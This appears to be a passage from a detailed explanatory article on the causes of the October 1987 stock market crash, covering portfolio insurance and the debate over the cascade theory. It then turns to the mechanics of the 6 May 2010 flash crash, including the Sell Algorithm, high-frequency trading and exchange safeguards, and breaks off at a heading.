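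Falling prices also triggered forced sales by investors who did not use portfolio insurance. Brokers demanded more collateral from customers who had sold put options, and closed out the positions of those who did not pay. Options traded only intermittently that day, so professional options traders hedged by selling futures or shares.

By the close on Monday, 604 million shares worth just under $21 billion had traded, and the Dow was down 22.6%. S&P 500 futures had fallen 29% on trading of almost $20 billion. Portfolio insurers had sold $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the volume excluding floor market makers, and three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of that. These sales were only a small fraction of what the insurers' models required. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) lists Wells Fargo, Bankers Trust, Morgan Guaranty and Leland O'Brien Rubinstein among the few firms that ran insurance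 programs. A few mutual funds sold another $900 million of shares in large blocks, about 90% of it from one group.

### Margin calls and the Federal Reserve

Monday's losses created a shortage of cash. Anyone who holds a futures contract must keep a deposit, called margin, with a broker, and must add to it when the contract loses value. The clearinghouse collects these payments through its member brokers and passes them to the traders who have gained. The clearinghouse of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange demanded $1.6 billion from its members during Monday's trading, but its rules delayed payment to the winners until Tuesday. The options clearinghouse collected another $1 billion. A firm that had lost on options and gained the same amount on futures still had to find cash for the loss at once.

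Together, the two clearinghouses called for another $3 billion on Tuesday morning. Members normally borrowed such sums from their banks for part of a day. This time, Carlson writes, the calls exceeded the banks' lending limits, and the banks were already worried about lending more to securities firms in a falling market. Some withdrew credit lines that they had not formally committed. If a large firm had failed to pay, its clearinghouse might have been unable to meet its own obligations.

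Before the New York market opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded with a one-sentence statement affirming its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity." It also supplied cash to the banking system, which lowered the overnight interest rate between banks from over 7.5% to about 7%. Officials of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York telephoned the heads of large banks to urge them to keep lending. After one such call, Citicorp's loans to securities firms reportedly rose to $1.4 billion, compared with a normal $200 million to $400 million.

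No clearinghouse defaulted, but fear of a default persisted. Two New York investment banks were due about $1.5 billion from the Chicago clearinghouse on Tuesday and did not receive it until after 3:00 p.m. Computer trouble had interrupted the Federal Reserve's payment system between New York and Chicago for part of the day. Rumours spread that the clearinghouse was insolvent, and some investors who might have bought cheap futures stayed away.

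### Tuesday: the discount as a warning

When trading began on 20 October, futures opened 10% higher, and the Dow gained almost 200 points in the first hour. Many buyers were value investors or traders closing out bets on a fall. Specialists, who held more than $1 billion of shares at the end of 19 October, opened trading at higher prices and used the demand to sell.

Insurers who worked with a one-day lag had sold on Monday only what Friday's fall required, so on Tuesday they had to sell in response to Monday's much larger fall. Insurers sold almost $900 million of futures in the first hour. The New York exchange had asked its members not to use DOT for program trades, which cut off most index arbitrage. Futures fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. and at one point were more than 40 points below the share index. At their lowest price, they implied a Dow of about 1,400.

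A discount of that size should have attracted buyers to futures, but many share investors had no authority to buy them, others feared that the clearinghouse would not pay, and arbitrageurs could not easily sell the matching shares. The Task Force compared the discount to a billboard warning share investors of further declines. Some investors expected arbitrageurs to start selling shares again, although the restrictions on DOT had stopped most arbitrageurs from doing so. Investors who sold shares or held back from buying for that reason were responding to sales that they expected but that did not take place.

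By 12:30 on Tuesday the Dow was just above 1,700. Portfolio insurers sold $2.8 billion of futures that day, bringing their five-day total to about $10.5 billion. They also sold at least $3.3 billion of shares over the five days. Under their formulas, they should have sold $20 billion to $30 billion over the same period.

### The improvised trading halts

Trading had already stopped in many individual shares. Over the course of Tuesday, specialists halted 175 of them, including some of the most active, because they could not match buyers and sellers. These halts soon affected other exchanges. The Chicago Board Options Exchange allowed trading in index options only when shares making up at least 80% of the index were trading, and it halted its main index option shortly before noon. Henry (1987), testifying for the exchange, said that officials had only fragmentary information about which shares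 were open, but believed that the proportion had fallen below 80%. The exchange began to reopen trading at 1:22 p.m. New York time and took two hours to finish.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in S&P 500 futures at 12:15, because trading had stopped in so many shares and it was rumoured that the whole New York exchange would close too. New York stayed open, and the Dow rose about 125 points in 45 minutes while futures trading was stopped.

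The Task Force gave three reasons for the rise: most insurers could no longer sell, share buyers no longer had a cheaper alternative in Chicago, and the discount had disappeared from their screens. Futures reopened just after 1:00 p.m. at 213, above their last price of 183 but still 17 points below the share index. Insurers resumed selling, and in the next half hour the Dow lost almost 100 points.

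The fall after the reopening makes it less likely that the earlier rise was a coincidence. But this was a single episode on a chaotic day, and other things were changing too. Some specialists used the pause to reopen their shares at higher prices, which raised the Dow directly. Investors also knew that companies had started to buy back their own shares. The halt removed both the insurers' orders and the visible discount, so it is impossible to tell from the price movements alone which had mattered more.

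### Corporate buybacks

The decline ended on Tuesday afternoon. Companies had begun to announce on Monday that they would buy their own shares, and early on Tuesday afternoon several of the largest US companies joined them. By evening the announced programs came to about $6.2 billion. These companies were buying because prices had fallen, whereas portfolio insurers sold when prices fell. The companies announced their plans in advance, so other investors knew there would be buyers if prices fell again.

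Only part of the money promised in the announcements can have reached the market that afternoon. Large investment banks were also buying futures, which narrowed the discount to about eight points and made it less alarming to share investors. The Dow rose 170 points from 2:00 to 3:30 p.m., then lost some of that gain in the last half hour to another round of program selling. It closed at 1,841, up 102 points on the day, then the largest one-day point gain on record.

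## Did portfolio insurance cause the 1987 crash?

Economists call the claim that portfolio insurance turned an ordinary decline into a crash the cascade theory. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms gave the best-known version, which runs as follows:

1. Bad news lowers share prices.
2. Portfolio insurers sell index futures in response, almost regardless of the price they get.
3. Futures become cheap compared with shares, so index arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares.
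4. Share prices fall again, and the insurers' rules call for more sales.
5. Other traders expect those sales and sell ahead of them, which speeds up the fall.

Portfolio insurers could have amplified the decline without starting it. The Task Force blamed the start on the trade deficit and the takeover tax bill. The dispute is about the size of the feedback gain. Without the loop, the market would have fallen about 28% instead of 31% if the gain was 0.1, but only about 9% if it was 0.7.

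### Shares of trading volume

Official estimates of portfolio insurance's share of futures selling on 19 October seem to conflict. The CFTC, using reports from 12 brokers and four portfolio insurers, estimated 12% to 24%. The Task Force put the share at over 40%.

Most of the difference comes from the two bodies' denominators. The Task Force excluded market makers on the Chicago floor and sellers it could not identify. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures that day out of almost $20 billion in all, or about 20%, which is within the CFTC's range. The two bodies' figures for index arbitrage are close. The CFTC put it at about 9% of New York volume, and the Task Force's $1.7 billion of arbitrage sales is about 8%.

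The Task Force's method measures selling pressure better. If a contract passes from a portfolio insurer through five market makers to a buyer who holds it, it adds six trades to the volume, but the market has only one sale to absorb. But the insurers' share of volume cannot show how far prices would have fallen without them.

### Minute-by-minute prices

*The October Crash*, a 1988 article by Santoni for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tested the theory on minute-by-minute prices from 16, 19 and 20 October. If each fall causes the next, a fall in one minute should make falls in the following minutes more likely. Falls in futures should also help to predict falls in shares, and vice versa.

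The alternative was an efficient market, whose prices already reflect everything traders know. In such a market, past changes in the futures price don't help predict the next one. Changes in the share index could still follow a pattern, because specialists smoothed prices and some prices in the index were out of date.

Santoni's results favoured the efficient market hypothesis. One-minute changes in the futures price were unrelated to earlier ones, except in the first 90 minutes of 19 October, when falls tended to be followed by rises. Past futures prices helped to predict share prices, but they do so in calm periods too. Past share prices did not help to predict futures prices, so Santoni found no evidence that falls in share prices led to further falls in futures prices, as the feedback loop would require.

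Santoni's finding is good evidence against a loop that ran from minute to minute, but insurers that ran their models once a day responded far more slowly. The test would also miss a loop that traders anticipated. If traders know that a fall will bring $1 billion of sales in the afternoon, they sell at once, and the price drops in one move instead of several. The futures price would then be as unpredictable as Santoni found it, even if insurance had deepened the fall. Shiller points out that Grossman and Leland had both proposed theories of this kind.

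Santoni also objected that the Dow lost more than 300 points on 19 October after index arbitrage had virtually stopped by about 1:30 p.m. According to the Task Force, the futures discount was by then directly discouraging share buyers in New York, so the loop could continue without arbitrage.

Another objection was that skilled fund managers would not have sold futures 15 points below the index, because this would have brought in about $7,500 less per contract than selling the shares. But several of the largest portfolio insurers could trade only futures, and out-of-date share prices made the gap look larger than it was.

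Peter Fortune, an economist at Tufts University, thought those out-of-date prices were the main reason for the discount. In *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) he concludes that the futures market worked correctly and that the stock market failed. But he accepts that the discount prompted further sales. That is still a feedback loop, though faster reporting of share prices might have weakened it.

### Was there enough bad news?

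If the gain was small, news must account for most of the fall. Rising interest rates are a plausible cause of the decline up to Friday 16 October. Peter Fortune uses a standard formula for the price-earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by its annual earnings:

m = 1/(r − h)

Here r is the return that investors require and h is the expected growth of earnings. A small rise in r reduces m by a percentage equal to about m times the rise. The ratio for the S&P 500 was about 20, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose by 0.32 percentage points from Tuesday to Friday. The formula therefore gives a fall of 20 × 0.32%, or 6.4%. The actual fall was about 10%.

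The takeover bill may explain some of the rest. Fortune describes a study by Mitchell and Netter of five announcements about the bill. The S&P 500 did unusually badly after the two that advanced it and unusually well after the three that weakened it. But the two bad days were 14 and 16 October, when interest rates were rising and portfolio insurers were selling.

Monday is much harder to explain. The S&P 500 fell 20% that day, and little had happened since Friday apart from Treasury Secretary Baker's weekend remarks about the dollar. Company insiders did not act as if their shares were worth a fifth less. Seyhun's study of more than 6,000 firms found that insiders bought unusually heavily in October 1987 and sold unusually little. The data are monthly, so many of these purchases may have come after the crash, but in that case the insiders presumably thought prices had fallen too far.

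### Falls in other countries

Portfolio insurance was an American strategy, but the crash was worldwide. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 fell more than 20%. The US fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Markets with computer-directed trading fell less on average than those without it.

Roll found that a market's beta explained its fall far better than its trading arrangements did. Beta measures how strongly a market usually moves with the world index. A market with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the index falls 1%. Roll estimated the betas from monthly returns between 1981 and September 1987, and concluded that each market had responded in its normal way to a worldwide fall.

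Defenders of the cascade theory reply that the selling spread from the United States. The Task Force thought New York was so dominant that other markets were bound to follow it. The order of events is inconclusive. On 19 October, Asian markets other than Japan's fell hours before New York opened, but New York had already fallen about 10% in the previous week. The Bank of England's *The equity market crash* (1988) dates the start of the downturn to 6 October in New York, when the Dow lost 3.5%.

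Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, give a later example of a fall that may have spread this way. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale sold €50 billion of German, British and euro-area stock index futures that a rogue trader had secretly bought. Swiss and Swedish shares fell 9.6% and 8.6%, about as much as British ones, although the bank had no futures on them to sell. Worries about American mortgages were also depressing markets, so the sales were not the only possible cause.

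Roll's comparison can show whether a country's own computerised trading made its fall worse, but not whether selling spread from New York and set off the falls everywhere. Similarly, beta predicts how a market responds to a worldwide fall without explaining why markets fell worldwide. Peter Fortune makes this criticism, noting that Roll gives no reason for such a sharp change in expectations.

But the reply does not easily explain why many markets fell further than the American one, or why most of them kept falling until the end of October while the United States and Canada did not. Other forces must have deepened the falls abroad, and they may have affected the United States too.

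### What investors said

One such force could be ordinary investors selling because prices were falling. Right after the crash, Shiller sent out a questionnaire, and 605 individual and 284 institutional investors replied. He asked them to rate, from one to seven, how important each of ten leading news stories from 19 October and the week before had been to them personally on the 19th. They could also add any other story.

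Ninety individuals and 55 institutions filled in the space. A third of those individuals and a fifth of those institutions mentioned too much debt, the most common theme. Only three institutions and no individuals mentioned the takeover bill. This is weak evidence against the bill as a trigger, because most respondents left the space blank and a small group of takeover speculators could have started the selling.

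About a third of the individual investors and half of the institutional investors in Shiller's survey said they had thought or talked about the crash of 1929 in the few days before 19 October. Shiller concludes that investors were unusually ready to believe in a crash. When prices fell sharply in the week of 12 October, many decided that one had begun, and sold.

This is also positive feedback, but among people rather than programs. It could have operated in countries without portfolio insurance, so it fits Roll's findings better than the cascade theory does. But a survey counts investors, not the money they manage, and the few institutions that used portfolio insurance accounted for billions of dollars of sales. People surveyed after a famous event may also remember more foreboding than they felt.

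### Leland and Rubinstein's defence

In 1988 Leland and Rubinstein argued that insurers had sold far too little to cause the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva quote the central calculation. On 19 October, insurers sold about 0.2% of the value of all US shares, or one share in 500, and the market fell about 20%. If the sales caused the fall, then the elasticity of demand was

0.2% / 20% = 0.01

The elasticity of demand for shares is the percentage of all shares that investors will buy for each 1% drop in price. Studies of individual shares had estimated it at 1 or more. With an elasticity of 1, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by 0.2%. The economists Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz reached a similar result with a model of competitive markets, in which portfolio insurance had about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the crash.

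One weakness of the argument is that it applies evidence about single shares to the whole market. Investors can sell shares in similar companies to buy one company's shares when they become slightly cheap. But if all shares become cheap together, investors have to use cash or sell bonds to buy them, and few can move large sums into shares in a day.

The calculation also assumes that buyers know the sales are mechanical. A buyer who thinks the seller has bad news will not see a lower price as a bargain. Leland helped develop this point into a model two years later.

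### Mistaking mechanical sales for bad news

Gerard Gennotte and Leland published the model in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990). A few of its investors have private information about what shares are worth. A few others, such as market makers, know something about why people are trading. Most can learn only from the price. When it falls, they think better-informed investors may have sold, so they lower their own estimate of what shares are worth.

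It is usually sensible for investors to lower their estimate of what shares are worth when they see others selling, but this is a mistake when the sellers are following a rule. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that investors will buy $10 billion of shares for each 1% that the price is below their estimate. If everyone knows that a $1 billion sale isn't based on news, their estimate doesn't change, and a 0.1% fall in the price attracts enough buyers.

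Now suppose buyers cannot tell why the price has fallen, and attribute 80% of any fall to bad news. After a 1% fall, they think shares are only 0.2% too cheap, so they buy $2 billion instead of $10 billion. The same sale then lowers the price by 0.5%.

Portfolio insurance adds to the difference. With $60 billion insured, insurers sell about $1.2 billion for each 1% fall:

| | Investors know the sales are mechanical | Investors suspect bad news |
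|---|---|---|
| Purchases per 1% fall | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Insurers' sales per 1% fall | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Feedback gain | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Total fall from an outside sale of $1 billion | 0.11% | 1.25% |

The outside sale does 11 times as much damage when investors misread the selling, although the insurers follow the same rule in both cases.

In the model, the price can also jump. Insurers sell faster as portfolios near their floors, but more slowly once they have few shares left. Suppose that in some range of prices they sell $2.5 billion for each 1% fall, while other investors buy only $2 billion. The market cannot settle in that range, because every fall brings more selling than buying. If a small piece of bad news pushes the price into the range, the price drops through it to a level where the insurers have nearly finished selling. Buying and selling balance again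 at that lower price, so there is no automatic rebound.

The model implies that announcing mechanical sales in advance should make them much less harmful, which was the idea behind sunshine trading. But the size of the effect depends on how many investors were well informed in October 1987 and how much of each fall the others attributed to news, and nobody measured either. The model answers the elasticity argument by showing that a small amount of selling could have caused a crash, but it doesn't show that such selling caused the crash in 1987.

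### Underestimating the amount of insurance

In *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (1992), Charles Jacklin, Allan Kleidon and Paul Pfleiderer argued that traders misjudged the extent of portfolio insurance before the crash, while prices were rising. Portfolio insurers buy as prices rise, and other traders see the purchases but not the reason for them. If those traders underestimate how many investors use portfolio insurance, they take some of this buying for a sign of good news, and prices rise too far.

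Suppose traders see $10 billion of net buying. They think portfolio insurers account for $2 billion and well-informed investors for $8 billion, and that each $1 billion of informed buying justifies a 1% rise. The price rises 8%. If insurers really bought $6 billion, only a 4% rise was justified. When the market turns and the insurers' sales reveal how many of them there are, traders correct their mistake and the price drops by about 4%, even if nothing has happened to the companies.

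Traders had good reason to misjudge how many assets were covered by portfolio insurance. Shiller searched a database of business periodicals and found six references to the strategy in 1985, 41 in 1986 and 36 in 1987 before the crash, so readers would have seen little sign that insured assets had more than quadrupled that year. McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, a textbook supplement, adds that investors might have been more reluctant to buy insurance if they had known how much selling it could cause.

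This account explains why prices stayed low after the crash better than theories in which they fell only because buyers were temporarily scarce. Under those theories, prices should have recovered once the selling stopped. According to the Task Force, the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in the days after the crash, which reversed the losses of Monday's last hour but left the index 20% to 24% below its level on 13 October. If the earlier price was a mistake, there was no reason for the market to return to it.

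However, the lasting fall is just as consistent with bad news or with Gennotte and Leland's model. Share prices had also risen to record levels in most other countries during 1987. Misread buying by American portfolio insurers is unlikely to explain all of those rises, so it may not be the main reason American prices rose.

### Predicting the fall from the amount sold

Kyle and Obizhaeva address the elasticity argument differently, by estimating how far a sale of a given size should move the price in a market as large as the one for US shares and comparing that estimate with the actual price change. Kyle had worked on the Task Force's staff in 1987.

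They measure time by counting bets, which they define as independent decisions to buy or sell. For a share near the bottom of the S&P 500, one bet arrives about every four minutes. For the US market as a whole, one arrives about every second, or 225 times as often. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore comparable to selling 5% of the daily volume in that single share every day for 225 days. By this reasoning, a busy market absorbs a given percentage of its volume less easily than a quiet one, the opposite of what is usually assumed.

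The formula is

L = 0.05% × q × (V/$40 million)^(1/3) × (σ/2%)^(4/3)

In this formula, q is the amount sold as a percentage of an average day's volume, V is that volume in 2005 dollars, and σ is the daily volatility. L is a logarithmic change, so the predicted fall is 1 − e^(−L). The $40 million and 2% are the daily volume and volatility of a benchmark share. The 0.05% comes from over 400,000 orders that institutions placed between 2001 and 2005 when they moved portfolios from one manager to another.

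"Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes" puts portfolio insurers' sales from 15 to 20 October 1987 at $13.75 billion, or 67% of the average daily volume in futures and New York shares combined. In the model's benchmark share, selling that percentage of daily volume would lower the price by about 3.3%. Adjusting for the market's larger size multiplies this by 9.3, and adjusting for its lower volatility multiplies it by 0.59. The result is a log price decline of about 18%, equivalent to a predicted fall of 16.8%. The Dow fell 32% from its level before the crash to its low on 20 October.

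They made the same calculation for four other episodes. The table also gives their results for a version in which price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold.

| Episode | Sold, % of a day's volume | Predicted fall | Predicted fall, square root | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sales by borrowers, October 1929 | 265% | 46.4% | 3.9% | 25% |
| Portfolio insurance, October 1987 | 67% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 32% |
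| One fund's futures sales, 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 22% |
| Société Générale, January 2008 | 28% | 10.8% | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Sell Algorithm, 6 May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.61% | 0.16% | 5.12% |

The main formula's prediction is close only for 2008. It gives nearly twice the actual fall for 1929, half the actual fall for 1987, and about an eighth for 2010. But all of its predictions are much closer than those based on an elasticity of 1, which would be 0.63% for 1987 and 0.03% for 2010.

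Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the 2010 fall was larger than the predicted 0.61% because the selling was so fast. The Sell Algorithm finished in about 20 minutes, while two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours. In a related model of theirs, the temporary part of price impact grows in proportion to speed. Selling 15 times as fast would raise the predicted fall from 0.61% to about 9%, which is more than the actual fall. They also estimate that sales this large occur several times a year, usually without a crash, so size alone cannot explain the May 2010 crash.

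The result for 1987 depends mainly on the assumption that price impact grows in direct proportion to the amount sold. If impact instead grows with the square root of that amount, the predicted fall drops from 16.8% to 1.3%. The orders from 2001 to 2005 do not establish which version is right, because the square-root version fits individual shares somewhat better overall, but the proportional one fits the largest 1% of orders in the most active shares slightly better. Sato and Kanazawa's results from Tokyo favour the square root, but they cover individual shares on mostly normal days. Changing the period used to measure volume and volatility matters much less, giving predictions from 11.9% to 16.8%.

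If the proportional version is right, insurers' sales account for about half of the 1987 fall, which implies a feedback gain of about 0.5. The gain could have been higher, because in October insurers sold less for each 1% fall than Leland had projected, and much less than their own models required. Leland told Congress in July 1987 that a one-day fall of 100 points in the Dow, about 4%, could require $4 billion of insurance sales. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, those sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4%, a gain of nearly 1.

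### What is agreed and what is not

The official studies agreed that the crash had no single cause and that economic news played a part. They disagreed about the role of program trading, as Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, showed in a comparison reprinted in *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988). The SEC called program trading "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines". The CFTC found no empirical support for a downward spiral in which hedging and arbitrage reinforced each other, although it listed portfolio insurers' sales as one source of Monday's selling. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, took no position.

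Karmel considered all the studies biased, though their findings could still be correct. The SEC wanted authority over index futures, and the CFTC, which already had it, wanted to keep it. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, concluded that arbitrage had not played a major role in the crash.

Nobody seriously disputes that portfolio insurers sold billions of dollars of shares and futures because prices had fallen, or that trading systems in New York could not cope, but there is disagreement about how far prices would have fallen anyway. The insurers' sales explain about half of the fall under one of Kyle and Obizhaeva's two versions of price impact, and about a twenty-fifth under the other. Even the larger estimate leaves a fall of about 15% unexplained, more than twice what the rise in interest rates would justify.

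## What happened on 6 May 2010?

Investigators had far better records of the 2010 crash than of the one in 1987. CFTC and SEC staff examined data on about 19 billion shares traded on 6 May, along with the best bid and offer on every exchange for each millisecond of the day. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September.

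Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* quotes the final report's description of two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. The E-mini stopped falling soon after 2:45 p.m. New York time. Most of the strangest share trades took place after that, while the E-mini was recovering.

### The market before the sale

Investors spent the day worrying that Greece would default on its debts. At a press conference that began at 8:30 a.m., the European Central Bank did not address whether it might buy Greek government bonds. The annual cost of insuring those bonds against default rose to 9.4% of the amount insured, from 8.4% the day before. Shortly after 1:00 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen.

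The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describe a significant but not extraordinary fall in share prices up to about 2:40 p.m. At 2:00 the Dow was down 161 points, or 1.5%, since the opening. But traders expected bigger swings. The VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility calculated from option prices, rose 22.5% between the opening and 2:30.

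According to the final report, buy orders in the E-mini order book shrank from almost $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30, so each sale moved the price more.

Some early theories blamed a typing error by a trader. The CFTC and SEC found no evidence of one, nor of hacking or terrorism.

### The Sell Algorithm and its first buyers

The mutual fund group that started the Sell Algorithm at 2:32 wanted to hedge shares it already owned against a fall in the market. The official reports do not name the group, but news organisations widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager based in Kansas. According to Rooney, the company said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading E-minis that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

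Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time for completing the sale. A minimum price would have stopped it partway through the fall, and a minimum time would have limited its speed.

According to the official chronology, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote, the first buyers were investors who wanted to own the futures, high-frequency traders and similar intermediaries, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the S&P 500 or shares in SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the index.

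Only investors who bought futures to keep them reduced the selling pressure permanently. Arbitrageurs moved it from Chicago to New York, as index arbitrageurs had done in 1987. High-frequency traders delayed it by buying in the first few minutes, but then they began to sell too.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the E-mini fell by about 3%. The FOW trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports the official finding that arbitrage pushed SPY down 3% in the same few minutes.

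High-frequency traders then rapidly bought contracts from one another and resold them, which the final report called a "hot potato" effect. According to FOW, they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. In those 15 seconds, according to the final report, the E-mini fell another 1.7% to its low for the day, 1,056.

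By 2:45:28, the Sell Algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell, but outstanding buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts.

### A loop through trading volume

The Sell Algorithm sold more when trading volume rose, regardless of price, whereas portfolio insurers had sold more when prices fell. Its rule also created a feedback loop, because volume included the algorithm's own sales and any trades that followed from them, such as high-frequency traders' resales of the same contracts.

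A simple model shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose other traders would trade B contracts a minute if the program did not exist, and each contract the program sells prompts m further trades. If total volume is V, the program sells 0.09V, and its sales and the trades that follow add 0.09(1 + m)V. So

V = B + 0.09(1 + m)V

and volume settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

The table shows the results for B = 10,000. The last column assumes that volume has already settled.

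| Further trades per contract sold (m) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 3 | 15,625 | 1,406 | 53 minutes |
| 8 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 16 minutes |

When m rises from 3 to 8, the program sells more than three times as fast, although its instructions are the same and no new investor has arrived. The term 0.09(1 + m) corresponds to the feedback gain in a price loop. If m is above about 10.1, the term exceeds 1, and volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell.

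Volume builds gradually because the program responds to the previous minute's volume. With m = 8, volume rises from 10,000 to 18,100 in the first minute, to about 24,700 in the second, and to about 47,400 by the tenth.

The real program sped up. It sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before 2:45. The CFTC and SEC found that it finished at around 2:51, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 at nearly 7,000 a minute. The loop would produce this acceleration, but alarmed investors would have traded more anyway. The model requires values for B and m, and the trading records do not show how much volume there would have been without the program.

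Kyle gives the same explanation for the acceleration in his lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. The hot-potato trading raised volume, so the program sold faster, which probably increased its temporary price impact. To meet its target of 9% of volume, the program had to sell another 90 contracts for every 1,000 that high-frequency traders passed among themselves, even though those trades had found hardly any lasting buyers.

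Traders normally use a volume target as a precaution. Heavy trading usually means that many independent buyers are present, so a program that limits its selling to 9% of the volume should not overwhelm them. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders who were trying to resell what they had just bought. The final report concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are moving sharply.

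### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had a safeguard called Stop Logic, designed to prevent chains of stop-loss orders. When the latest price triggers stop-loss orders, the system calculates where the price would end up if they all went through. If the price would move outside a set range, which was six index points in either direction for the E-mini, the system pauses trading before the orders go through.

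Suppose the last trade was at 1,060 and triggered stop-loss orders to sell 800 contracts, but buyers wanted only 600 contracts at 1,054 or higher. Filling every order would push the price down by more than six points, so the exchange would pause trading.

During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match any. It then held an auction to set a single reopening price, as it did at the start of each trading day. Five seconds gave people little time to think, but it was long enough for trading programs to post new orders. A buyer who arrived during the pause also joined an auction with many other traders instead of trading alone against the next sell order.

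When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and then started to rise. The E-mini was at 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53, almost 6% above its low. The Sell Algorithm was still running for most of that time and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to keep prices falling once buyers had returned.

The timing suggests that the pause helped bring buyers back, but prices might have turned around then anyway. Stop Logic had paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, when, according to the CFTC and SEC, market conditions were similar to those on 6 May.

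### Why automated firms stopped quoting shares

The pause applied only to the E-mini. In the stock market, many automated firms decided separately to stop trading, each for its own reasons.

Some trading firms were worried about their data. A firm that earns a fraction of a cent per share can lose heavily if it trades on a wrong price, so its programs stop when the incoming figures look implausible, as a fall of 5% in a few minutes did. Heavy trading had also delayed some market data, so a firm that compared several feeds might find discrepancies between them.

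Other checks limited the firm's own risk by pausing its programs when a price had moved by more than a set amount, when the firm had lost too much that day, or when it had bought as many shares as its limits allowed. Market makers had been buying while prices fell, so many were approaching those limits at the same time.

Another reason, according to the final report, was that exchanges can cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices, and firms did not know which trades would be cancelled. If a firm bought shares at $5 and resold them at $30, and the exchange later cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them at the market price at that time. This made it riskier to buy at very low prices, which was when the market most needed buyers.

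After a pause, someone usually had to decide whether it was safe to restart. According to the final report, some firms kept trading but widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or offered to trade fewer shares. Others withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading but could handle only a limited number of shares that way.

Each of these checks made sense for the firm that used it. But the firms were watching the same prices, so a single fall could trigger many checks at once. Their withdrawal made the next fall larger, which triggered checks at other firms.

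The CFTC and SEC asked each exchange about the ten firms that had supplied the most liquidity there. Together, these firms still supplied more liquidity than they took between 2:00 and 3:00, and they supplied more as volume jumped at about 2:40. The exchanges' figures don't necessarily contradict the account above, because they add up all shares and leave out prices. A firm could have traded more in the largest companies while abandoning hundreds of small funds, or it could have kept buying at prices far below the last trade.

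### Differences between the exchanges

About a dozen exchanges and many private venues traded the same shares, and they had different rules for volatile markets. On the New York Stock Exchange, a large price move in a share triggered a "liquidity replenishment point", which switched that share from automatic trading to a slower manual auction. The exchange still displayed a price, but traders could not trade at it immediately, and other exchanges were allowed to ignore it.

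Trading in more than 200 stocks was slowed in this way for over a second between 2:00 and 2:30, and in about 1,000 between 2:30 and 3:00. Critics said the slowdowns sent sell orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, while supporters said they gave buyers in New York time to arrive. The New York exchange did not have to cancel any trades, which favours the supporters' view of its own market but doesn't show what happened to orders that went elsewhere.

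However, the critics' argument cannot explain most of the extreme prices. Almost 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so its slowdowns could not have affected them directly.

Another rule let an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to reply. Nasdaq did this to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, at 2:37, and a smaller Nasdaq exchange followed a minute later. This may have cut some sellers off from buyers on Arca. But the CFTC and SEC knew of no broker or other exchange that did the same before the market reached its low, so most traders could still send orders to Arca directly.

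### Retail orders reach the exchanges

Retail brokers usually send small investors' orders to dealers rather than to an exchange. The dealers trade with the customers directly, buying from some and selling to others, which works well when buy and sell orders roughly balance. On the afternoon of 6 May, most customers wanted to sell, and a dealer who kept buying from them would have built up a large holding of falling shares. The final report found that these dealers began sending most or all of the orders to the exchanges instead.

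The preliminary figures fit this account. Trades outside the exchanges made up 22.5% of all trades between 2:20 and 2:40, but only about 15% in the next 20 minutes. Their number fell by 14% while the total number of trades rose by 28%. These figures also include trades on private venues, so they do not show exactly how many orders the dealers passed on.

The extra sell orders reached the exchanges just as automated market makers were leaving. Dealers and market makers both wanted to avoid holding more falling shares. But by protecting themselves, the dealers added to the selling that the remaining market makers had to absorb.

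### Sales at one cent

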